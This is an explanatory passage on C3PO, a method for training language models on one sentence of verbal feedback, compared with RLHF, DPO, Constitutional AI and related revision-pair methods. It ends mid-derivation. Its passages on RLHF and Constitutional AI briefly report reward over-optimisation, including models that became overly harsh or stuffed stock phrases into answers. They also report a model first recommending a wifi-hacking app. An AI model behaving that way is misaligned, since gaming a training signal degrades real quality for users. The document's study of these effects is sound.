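# Learning from natural-language feedback by constrained preference optimisation, compared with RLHF

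## RLHF, direct preference optimisation and feedback in words

Verbal feedback is a comment in ordinary language on how a language model behaves or should behave. People often give chatbots such feedback, but the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation, or as long as the comment stays in the model's prompt. Making it permanent requires changing the model's parameters. The best-known way to do this from human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses comparisons between answers rather than written comments.

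In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model on a single sentence of feedback. Their running example is a user who says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user wants the model to leave emojis out of emails to the boss and to write everything else as before, including emails to friends. If the model also drops emojis from emails to friends, it has overgeneralised, meaning that it has applied the feedback to prompts the feedback doesn't cover. A request to write to the boss about a deadline is an in-scope prompt. A request for a birthday email to a friend is near-scope, because it resembles the in-scope prompts but the feedback does not apply to it. A question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

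Overgeneralisation could arise if, for example, the training data consist only of emails to the boss. An update that removes emojis everywhere fits those data as well as one that removes them only from emails to the boss, so the data do not favour the narrower change. Stephan and colleagues' method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), addresses this by building on existing techniques from RLHF and related kinds of fine-tuning.

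### Supervised fine-tuning and the RLHF pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over answers a policy. Every method below adjusts $\theta$ to make some answers more probable and others less.

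Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of them. Developers collect a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with good answers and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the answers in the data, token by token. Somebody or something has to write those answers, and the loss contains no examples of what to avoid. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sees a main difference from RLHF here, since RLHF works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds of response are worse.

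RLHF normally starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Lambert treats as canonical the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the supervised stage (about 13,000 training prompts). The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them, four to nine at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

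The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To get from "this one is better" to a number, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which supposes that each answer has a hidden score and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

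The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ leads by one point and 88% when it leads by two. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. Developers fit the reward model's parameters $\phi$ by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$, averaged over all the comparisons, where $y^+$ is the answer the judge preferred and $y^-$ is the other. This pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

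The judgements behind these scores are fairly noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with just under 70%.

The last stage trains the language model to score well. It answers prompts, the reward model grades the answers, and the training algorithm raises the probability of answers with high grades. The objective is

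$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ from the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$. The other term is a penalty, also averaged over the prompts. In it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers from the model being trained. Because that model comes first in the divergence, the penalty is large when it often gives answers that the reference model would hardly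 ever give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

Without the penalty, training could push the model towards answers that the reward model scores unreliably, because the reward model was trained only on answers like the original model's. The result would be over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect measure of quality goes so far that true quality falls. The penalty also helps to keep the answers varied.

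The KL penalty does less to protect unrelated behaviour. The formula doesn't distinguish prompts where a change is welcome from prompts where it is not, so in RLHF the reward model has to learn that distinction from the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem: even with the KL penalty, their model became worse than GPT-3 at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced this decline by adding a term to the objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training data. C3PO also adds terms to preserve old behaviour, but applies them to particular prompts.

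An answer is a string of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's parameters. They use reinforcement learning instead, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO needs another network, a critic, to estimate the expected reward, which it compares with the reward each answer receives. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular variant that uses less compute, group relative policy optimisation, which drops the critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt.

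Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. He considers it particularly useful for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

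### How direct preference optimisation removes the reward model

The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then dividing by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. For each prompt, the objective can be rearranged as $-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\theta$, and the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

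A toy case shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives the better one a probability of 10%, and the reward is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse. The optimal policy then gives the better answer a probability of 23% when $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

For real language models the formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

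$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and the term cancels. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Putting the model under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

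$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The average is over preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. Each logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ times that logarithm acts as an implicit reward. At the start the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. Each step then raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model's output could degenerate.

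Stephan and colleagues omit $\beta$ from their printed formula for the DPO loss, which amounts to setting it to 1. In their training runs they set it to 0.1, and they include it in their mathematical account of what C3PO learns. With $\beta = 1$, for the better answer to lead the worse by two points of implicit reward, its odds against the worse must grow about sevenfold relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, they must grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. This is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, the factor is an increase of about 10% per token.

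DPO thus needs no separate reward model, no critic and no newly generated answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to six billion parameters, where it did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, it became popular some months later, once developers had discovered that it needed a lower learning rate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO keeps the KL penalty implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. But the loss is computed only on the prompts and answers in the dataset, so no term holds the model to its old behaviour on prompts unlike any in the data.

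### Context distillation and adapters

Another line of work starts from instructions. A model that reads "no emojis in emails to my boss" in its prompt will often comply, but the instruction takes up room in the prompt and costs computation every time. Context distillation, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced, fine-tunes the model to answer without the instruction as it would have answered with it. The loss is

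$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $C$ is the instruction or other context, $X$ is text, $p_0$ is the original model with the context in view and $p_\theta$ is the model under training, which does not see it.

Fine-tuning on the context itself would have a different effect, as a small experiment in the same paper illustrates. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, so it does not predict 64 at the start of a new text. By the same logic, training on the emoji sentence would mainly make a model more likely to write that sentence. Distillation worked about as well as prompting on many of the paper's tests, though people who talked to both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

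Stephan and colleagues use a simple form of the technique as a baseline. They collect answers written with access to the feedback, delete the feedback, and run supervised fine-tuning on the prompts and answers. Like DPO, this baseline has no term in its training objective for prompts outside its data. For all their fine-tuning they use low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that freezes the model's weight matrices and trains pairs of much smaller matrices whose products are added to them.

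### What a comparison omits and what a sentence omits

Suppose a judge compares two drafts of an email to the boss, one with emojis and one without, and picks the one without. That draft may also be shorter or more formal, and a reward model trained on this pair could learn to favour any of those features. It is also unclear from the choice whether the judge would want the same in an email to a friend. With comparisons alone, answering either question takes more pairs, varied in the right ways. The user answers both in one sentence by naming the fault and the occasions on which it counts as one.

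Other papers describe the same gap more generally. The robotics paper *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) notes that a pairwise comparison contains at most one bit of information, and gives this as a reason for learning from remarks such as "the robot should move faster". *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists how strongly a person prefers one answer, and why, among the things that comparisons and rankings leave out. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the original language they keep, and ranks preference pairs as the most compressed.

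*LILO* (2025) compares natural-language feedback with pairwise comparisons in Bayesian optimisation, a method of searching for a good option when each trial uses a lot of resources. In its experiments, a single statement in natural language could do better than as many as 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons. This figure counts messages without accounting for the effort behind them, and the paper notes that the effort of answering in words is hard to weigh against that of comparing options. The experiments also concern a search for preferred outcomes, so the figure does not directly apply to changing a language model's behaviour.

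Feedback in words also leaves out information. The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses need a prompt and two answers as input, which a comparison includes but the emoji sentence lacks. It is also unclear whether the sentence covers a text message to the boss, or an email to a whole team that includes the boss, and it does not supply the wording of a better email. Somebody has to work out how it applies to each new prompt before training can begin. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) acknowledges that people can convey far more per judgement in language, but calls fitting a reward model to such feedback a challenging problem, because speech is imprecise and usage differs between cultures. People also have preferences that they could not put into words but recognise when they see two answers side by side, and for those a comparison may be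 the only feedback available.

### C3PO in outline

C3PO uses language models to interpret the feedback. From the user's sentence, OpenAI's GPT-4 generates prompts to which the feedback applies and near-scope prompts to which it does not; unrelated prompts come from an existing dataset. The model being corrected answers all the prompts, then rewrites its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Each original answer and its rewrite form a preference pair. Training applies the DPO loss to these pairs and, in the same run, supervised fine-tuning on the model's original answers to the near-scope and unrelated prompts, which discourages changes in how it responds to such prompts.

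Stephan and colleagues call this "reinforcement learning from verbal feedback", although C3PO has no separate reward model and uses two ordinary supervised losses. All the data exist before training starts, so the model generates no new answers for grading during training. The link to reinforcement learning comes through DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues showed optimises the same KL-regularised objective as RLHF by a different method. Tayal and colleagues use the similar term "verbal reinforcement learning" much more broadly, including for systems that read criticism and try again without any change to their parameters.

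## How one sentence of feedback becomes preference data

To train on a piece of feedback, C3PO needs prompts, answers to them, and a way to tell which answers are better. Stephan and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the model to answer specific Python coding questions, such as those about syntax or popular libraries, with "only a code snippet" and no explanation before or after it.

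Feedback of this kind has two parts: a domain (specific Python coding questions) and an effect (giving only the code). GPT-4 writes prompts from templates that include the domain but not the effect, so it chooses them by subject alone. The effect is used later, when the model being corrected rewrites its answers.

### Writing the prompts

GPT-4 first lists 32 categories of prompt. The template specifies that each category should be only slightly broader than the domain and could easily produce questions outside that domain. GPT-4 then reviews the list and widens any category that is too narrow to produce such questions. In one of the template's examples, the domain is direct messages on social media, and the second pass changes "Communicating with strangers via DM" to "Communicating with strangers". For the Python feedback, the categories include "Data structures in various languages" and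 "Statistical computing in different environments", which both cover questions about Python and other languages.

For each category, GPT-4 then writes in-scope prompts of one to three sentences. Under the template, each prompt must be so clearly within the domain that someone who had to edit every response in that domain would have to edit the response to it. Each prompt must also include all the facts needed for a good answer, and GPT-4 may invent those facts. Two of the Python prompts are "Write a basic Queue class in Python" and "How can I implement backprop in Python?" (backprop is the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network).

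The template for near-scope prompts requires GPT-4 to write prompts that are in the category and close to the domain, but so clearly outside the domain that the same editor would never have to change a response. GPT-4 again drafts a list and then corrects it. In the template's example, the domain is the quality of Airbus aeroplanes and the category is plane crashes. The draft includes a request for a news story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality issue, which belongs to the domain, so the corrected list changes Airbus to Boeing. The near-scope prompts for the Python feedback include "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" and "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"

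Stephan and colleagues drew the out-of-scope prompts at random from the Open Instruction Generalist dataset, so these prompts do not depend on the feedback. The dataset is a public collection from the organisation LAION that mixes mathematics, question answering and chat. One example of an out-of-scope prompt is a request to explain relativity in a paragraph.

Each piece of feedback comes with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts. The paper uses the same symbol for the size of these two sets and the in-scope set, which implies another 960 in-scope prompts, or 30 per category. Stephan and colleagues set aside a fifth of the prompts in each category for testing and use the rest for training and validation.

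### Answering and rewriting

The model being corrected, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in these experiments, now answers every prompt without seeing the feedback. For near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, such as the one about Python and Julia, the model's answer, whatever it is, goes into the dataset unchanged as an example of behaviour to keep.

In-scope prompts go through one more step, in which the model receives the prompt, its old answer and the feedback, with instructions to write a high-quality answer that incorporates the feedback and keeps everything from the old answer that matters for answering correctly. Before rewriting, the model writes two or three sentences on what it notices in the old answer and what it needs to change. This turns the user's general comment into a critique of a specific answer, which is presumably where the "contextualized critiques" in C3PO's name come from.

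Take the request for a queue class. The original answer might introduce the class in a sentence, give the code, and then explain in a paragraph what each method does. A good revision would consist of the code alone:

```python
class Queue:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []

    def enqueue(self, item):
        self.items.append(item)

    def dequeue(self):
        return self.items.pop(0)
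```

The two answers form a revision pair, with the rewrite marked as better. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $z$ the feedback, the worse answer is sampled as $y^- \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$ and the better one as $y^+ \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^-, z)$. C3PO treats the rewrite as better because of how the model produced it, without anyone comparing the two. Knowing the distributions that both answers are sampled from also makes it possible to derive what DPO should learn from them.

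The same model writes both answers and GPT-4 contributes only the prompts, so the data contain no demonstrations from a stronger model. The value of the pairs therefore depends on whether the original model can follow the feedback when it is included in the input.

### Why near-scope prompts locate the boundary

The in-scope pairs show the model what to change but are compatible with many rules about when to change it. The table below lists four such rules for the Python feedback and the prompts each would affect.

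| Rule for leaving out explanations | Queue class in Python (in-scope) | C++ libraries for trees (near-scope) | Python or Julia for NLP (near-scope) | Relativity in a paragraph (out-of-scope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On any prompt about programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| On any prompt that mentions Python | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| On specific Python coding questions | Yes | No | No | No |

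All four rules fit the in-scope pair. Keeping the old answer about relativity rules out only the first. The two near-scope prompts together rule out every rule except the one the user intended. More out-of-scope prompts, about cooking or the Haitian revolution, would not help to choose between the last three rules. Such prompts differ from a Python question in nearly every respect, so almost any rule would leave their answers unchanged. Near-scope prompts share a category with the in-scope ones and differ from them in fewer ways, which makes it easier to tell which difference matters. Out-of-scope prompts still help protect the model's unrelated abilities.

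The near-scope prompts also affect which rules the data can exclude. A fifth rule, leaving out explanations whenever the user asks for code in any language, fits all four prompts in the table. A request for a queue class in C++ would rule it out. GPT-4 probably wrote some requests like that among the 960 near-scope prompts, but the template doesn't require it to cover every condition in the feedback.

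*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) uses a similar division when it generates new training examples from a model's failures. Its "positive" examples need the same correction as the failure, and its "negative" ones are similar cases where the correction should not apply. A third type, "boundary", changes a key condition at the edge of the problem. C3PO has no equivalent, because its templates specify prompts that are clearly in or clearly out of scope.

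### Constitutional AI: revisions first, comparisons later

Models were revising their own answers to fit written rules before C3PO. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this approach to make a chatbot less harmful without human labels of harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, using RLHF, and collected 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written about 42,000 of these, and a language model had generated the rest. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then criticises its answer and rewrites it to advise against hacking as an invasion of privacy. The model repeated this cycle of criticism and revision four times for each prompt, each time with an instruction picked at random from 16 principles about harm.

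Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, but not on the original answers. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. Those answers serve much the same purpose as C3PO's near-scope and out-of-scope data, although Bai and colleagues did not choose the prompts for their closeness to harmful ones.

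Comparisons came in only at the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose between them in a multiple-choice question that included one of the principles. These choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, became the training data for a reward model, and the rest of the process followed RLHF. The two answers are separate attempts at the same prompt, so they may differ in many ways unrelated to the principle. Both may also violate it, and then the judging model can only pick the less bad one.

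In this scheme, the judge's probabilities reflect uncertainty about which answer is better. Bai and colleagues got much better results from training on these probabilities than from rounding them to 0 or 1. C3PO's labels leave out this uncertainty because they always mark the rewrite as better, even when the model has barely improved the answer.

Crowdworkers found the model from the second stage more harmless than both the model trained only on revisions and models trained with ordinary RLHF. But when training went on too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. This over-optimisation resembles overgeneralisation, because a phrase that suits some answers appears in most of them.

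Bai and colleagues also tested whether the written critique was necessary. With small models, critiques led to revisions that scored better for harmlessness, but with large models they made no noticeable difference. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

Written principles are still in use in 2026. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models, it described how Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, suitable responses and rankings of possible responses.

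### Direct Principle Feedback: training on the revision pair

Constitutional AI produces an original answer and a revision of it, but never uses the two as a preference pair. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) apply DPO directly to such pairs instead of ranking separate answers. They developed this method at about the same time as C3PO.

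The test was whether a model could avoid a topic when told to. For instance, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have instructions not to discuss American ones. The paper's name refers to how hard it is not to think about a pink elephant once somebody has mentioned it, and some language models have a similar problem. OpenHermes-7B, an open model, mentioned the topic in 33% of test conversations when given no instruction about it, and in 36% when told to avoid it.

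Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 produce about 2,500 pairs of contrasting topics, such as Nike and Adidas. Another model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden topic. The same model then criticised the chatbot's last message and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted topic. The rewrites often failed to remove the forbidden topic when the prompt included the plan, so the researchers left the plan out at this stage. The final dataset had 162,000 conversations.

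After training, the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the forbidden topic in 17% of conversations when told to avoid it. The rate for the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 34% to 15%. Llama-2-13B-Chat reached 25% and GPT-4 13% with the same kind of instruction. GPT-4 also did the grading, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators 98.5% and 94.5% of the time on a sample of 200 answers. The test topics did not appear in the training data, so the models had learnt to follow this type of instruction rather than memorising which topics to avoid.

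Without an instruction, the trained models mentioned the topics in 34% of conversations, about as often as before, and their scores on general benchmarks changed little. The new behaviour was therefore limited to conversations with an instruction, even though the method has no separate loss for preserving old answers. Castricato and colleagues had chosen a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.5 to keep the models close to their original behaviour. It was also easier for their models to determine when to change, because the prompt contained the instruction, whereas a model trained with C3PO has to infer from the user's request alone whether the feedback applies. C3PO needs a new round of training for each piece of feedback, while Direct Principle Feedback trains a model once to handle many topics.

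The experiment shows that revision pairs can work well with DPO. Castricato and colleagues did not train a comparison model on pairs chosen by a judge, so their results don't show whether revision pairs work better.

### CLAIR and the case for minimal contrast

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two answers in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the quality that makes one better. Otherwise training can lower the loss by exploiting any difference between them, relevant or not.

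Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) takes an answer from the model being trained and has a stronger model improve it. The stronger model receives a template with instructions to make a minimal improvement in clarity, correctness and engagement, and to copy everything that needs no correction. In one example, the original answer counts two Paris restaurants in a table of five. The revision corrects the number to three and keeps the answer's outline.

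D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each with five different objectives, including DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone. GPT-4-turbo was the reviser, the judge of Llama's own answers, and the stronger model in the fourth dataset. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% before this training, and each improvement is for the best of 18 checkpoints.

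| Source of the pairs | Better answer | Worse answer | Gain with the best objective | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| Judge, Llama's own answers | The one the judge preferred | The other one | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Judge, other models' answers | The one the judge preferred | The other one | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| Stronger model preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 2.45 | −5.00 |

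Comparing the first and last rows gives the most direct evidence for minimal contrast. In both datasets GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answers and Llama the worse ones, but in the last row GPT-4-turbo answered from scratch. The pairs in the last row made the model worse under every objective that uses both answers. The best result, 2.45 points, came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the worse answers.

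The advantage over judge-selected pairs is harder to interpret. CLAIR's better answers came from a stronger model, while the judge chose between two answers written by Llama, so some of the three-point difference may come from the quality of GPT-4-turbo's writing. The test has 988 questions, so three points is only about 30 questions. On the August version of the same benchmark, the best results were much closer, at 5.95 points for CLAIR and 5.35 for judge-selected pairs. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the judge-selected pairs did better.

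With plain DPO, which C3PO also uses, revision pairs did much worse than judge-selected pairs on the June version and about equally well on the August version (5.05 against 5.20 points). One likely reason for the weaker June result is that training can reduce DPO's loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the worse answer's probability falls further. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, notes that this is a particular risk when the two answers are very similar.

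The objective that worked best with CLAIR, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call APO-zero, treats the answers separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)\big) + \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the same implicit reward as in DPO. The first term always gets smaller when the better answer becomes more probable, and the second when the worse answer becomes less probable. This suits CLAIR, because its better answers are generally better than what the model would write. When the preferred answers are worse than the model's own, raising their probability can harm the model. This was often true of the answers from other models in the third dataset, where a variant that lowers the probability of both answers worked best.

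Later work does not settle how different the two answers should be. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that favours large differences in reward and small differences in wording and in probability under the reference model, which fits the argument for minimal contrast. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred answer often matters more than the choice of the rejected one. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods try to make the contrast as strong as possible while others keep it small, and argues that rejected answers should instead reflect the difference between the current model and the desired one.

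C3PO is limited by the quality of the preferred answer, because the model has to write that answer itself. Its reason for using small contrasts also differs somewhat from CLAIR's. CLAIR's revisions improve many things at once, whereas all of C3PO's pairs for one piece of feedback should differ in the same respect. If the revision removes the explanation in every pair while other changes vary at random, the consistent change should affect the model most.

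### Where the data can go wrong

GPT-4 may misjudge the scope of the feedback. "Specific Python coding questions" could cover only requests to write code, or it could also include requests to explain what some code does. GPT-4 has to choose one reading without asking the user, and a wrong choice can produce the wrong behaviour even if every later step works perfectly. If it treats requests for explanation as in-scope prompts, the model learns to answer them with code alone, whereas if it treats them as near-scope prompts, training encourages the model to keep explaining.

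GPT-4 may also avoid difficult cases, since the templates specify prompts to which the feedback clearly does or does not apply. An email to a whole team that includes the boss is too ambiguous to qualify as either in-scope or near-scope, so the trained model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from clearer cases. Stephan and colleagues drew the out-of-scope set at random from a general dataset, so it could contain an occasional Python question, and training would then encourage the model to keep the explanations that the user wanted to remove.

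Revisions can fail as well. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that language models struggle to incorporate external feedback fully on tasks such as five-digit multiplication and competition mathematics. Leaving out emojis is much easier than correcting a calculation, but some of the feedback in Stephan and colleagues' experiments is also demanding, such as a request for greetings in iambic pentameter. If the revision doesn't follow the feedback, the two answers differ only in ways unrelated to it, and DPO trains on those differences. The same happens if the original answer already complied. For example, a model that rarely uses emojis in emails to a boss would produce many pairs in which neither answer has any.

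Castricato and colleagues guarded against both problems by discarding conversations where the forbidden topic was missing from the original message or still present in the revised one. Stephan and colleagues describe no such filter. A simple program could check both answers for feedback about emojis or code snippets, but a language model would have to judge them for feedback about tone, which would bring back some of the uncertainty that revision pairs avoid.

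A revision can also follow the feedback and change other things. The new version of the queue class might drop useful comments or store its items differently. C3PO's template leaves room for such changes because it includes an instruction to write a high-quality answer but none to keep changes minimal. Its instruction to keep everything important can also conflict with the feedback. For the question about backpropagation, part of the explanation may well be important to a correct answer, yet the user has asked for code only. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, repeatedly revising answers to make them less harmful raised their harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores.

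D'Oosterlinck and colleagues rejected revisions that changed the length of an answer too much. They found that such changes mostly happened when the reviser had misunderstood its instructions. This filter and a formatting check reduced their 32,000 prompts to about 29,000 pairs. The same filter would work poorly for the Python feedback, where a correct revision may be much shorter than the original, so a useful check has to account for what the user asked for.

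Finally, the 32 categories may not cover how people actually use the model. GPT-4 writes short, self-contained requests, while a programmer might paste in an error message and ask for a fix without mentioning Python. Someone who wants different emails to their boss may refer to the boss only by name. C3PO's test prompts would not reveal this gap, because they come from the same categories and templates as the training prompts. To find it, researchers would need requests from real users, labelled to show where those users wanted their feedback to apply.

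## What a model learns from pairs of original and revised answers

C3PO's preference data always prefers the revised answer to the original. Because this rule can be written down, unlike the rule behind a judge's choices in most preference data, Stephan and colleagues can work out which model DPO would produce with unlimited data and training.

### The reward that the pairs imply

Let $\pi^-$ be the original model's distribution over answers and $\pi^+$ the distribution of its revisions. Imagine drawing one answer from each, shuffling the two and labelling them $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $y_1$ is the revision, the probability of drawing this pair is $\pi^+(y_1\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2\mid x)$. If $y_2$ is the revision, it is $\pi^+(y_2\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_1\mid x)$. A fair shuffle makes the two cases equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the revision, and therefore the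 preferred answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^+(y_1\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2\mid x)}{\pi^+(y_1\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2\mid x) + \pi^+(y_2\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_1\mid x)}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\pi^-(y_1\mid x)\,\pi^-(y_2\mid x)$ turns this into

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_1)+\rho(y_2)}, \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $e^{r(x,y)} = \rho(y)$. The reward behind the data is therefore

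$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)},$$

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and makes no difference. An answer has a high reward if the model writes it much more often when revising than when answering normally. That is not quite the same as being a good answer.

The rest follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. In C3PO the reference model is the original model, $\pi^-$, so the optimum is

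$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^-(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

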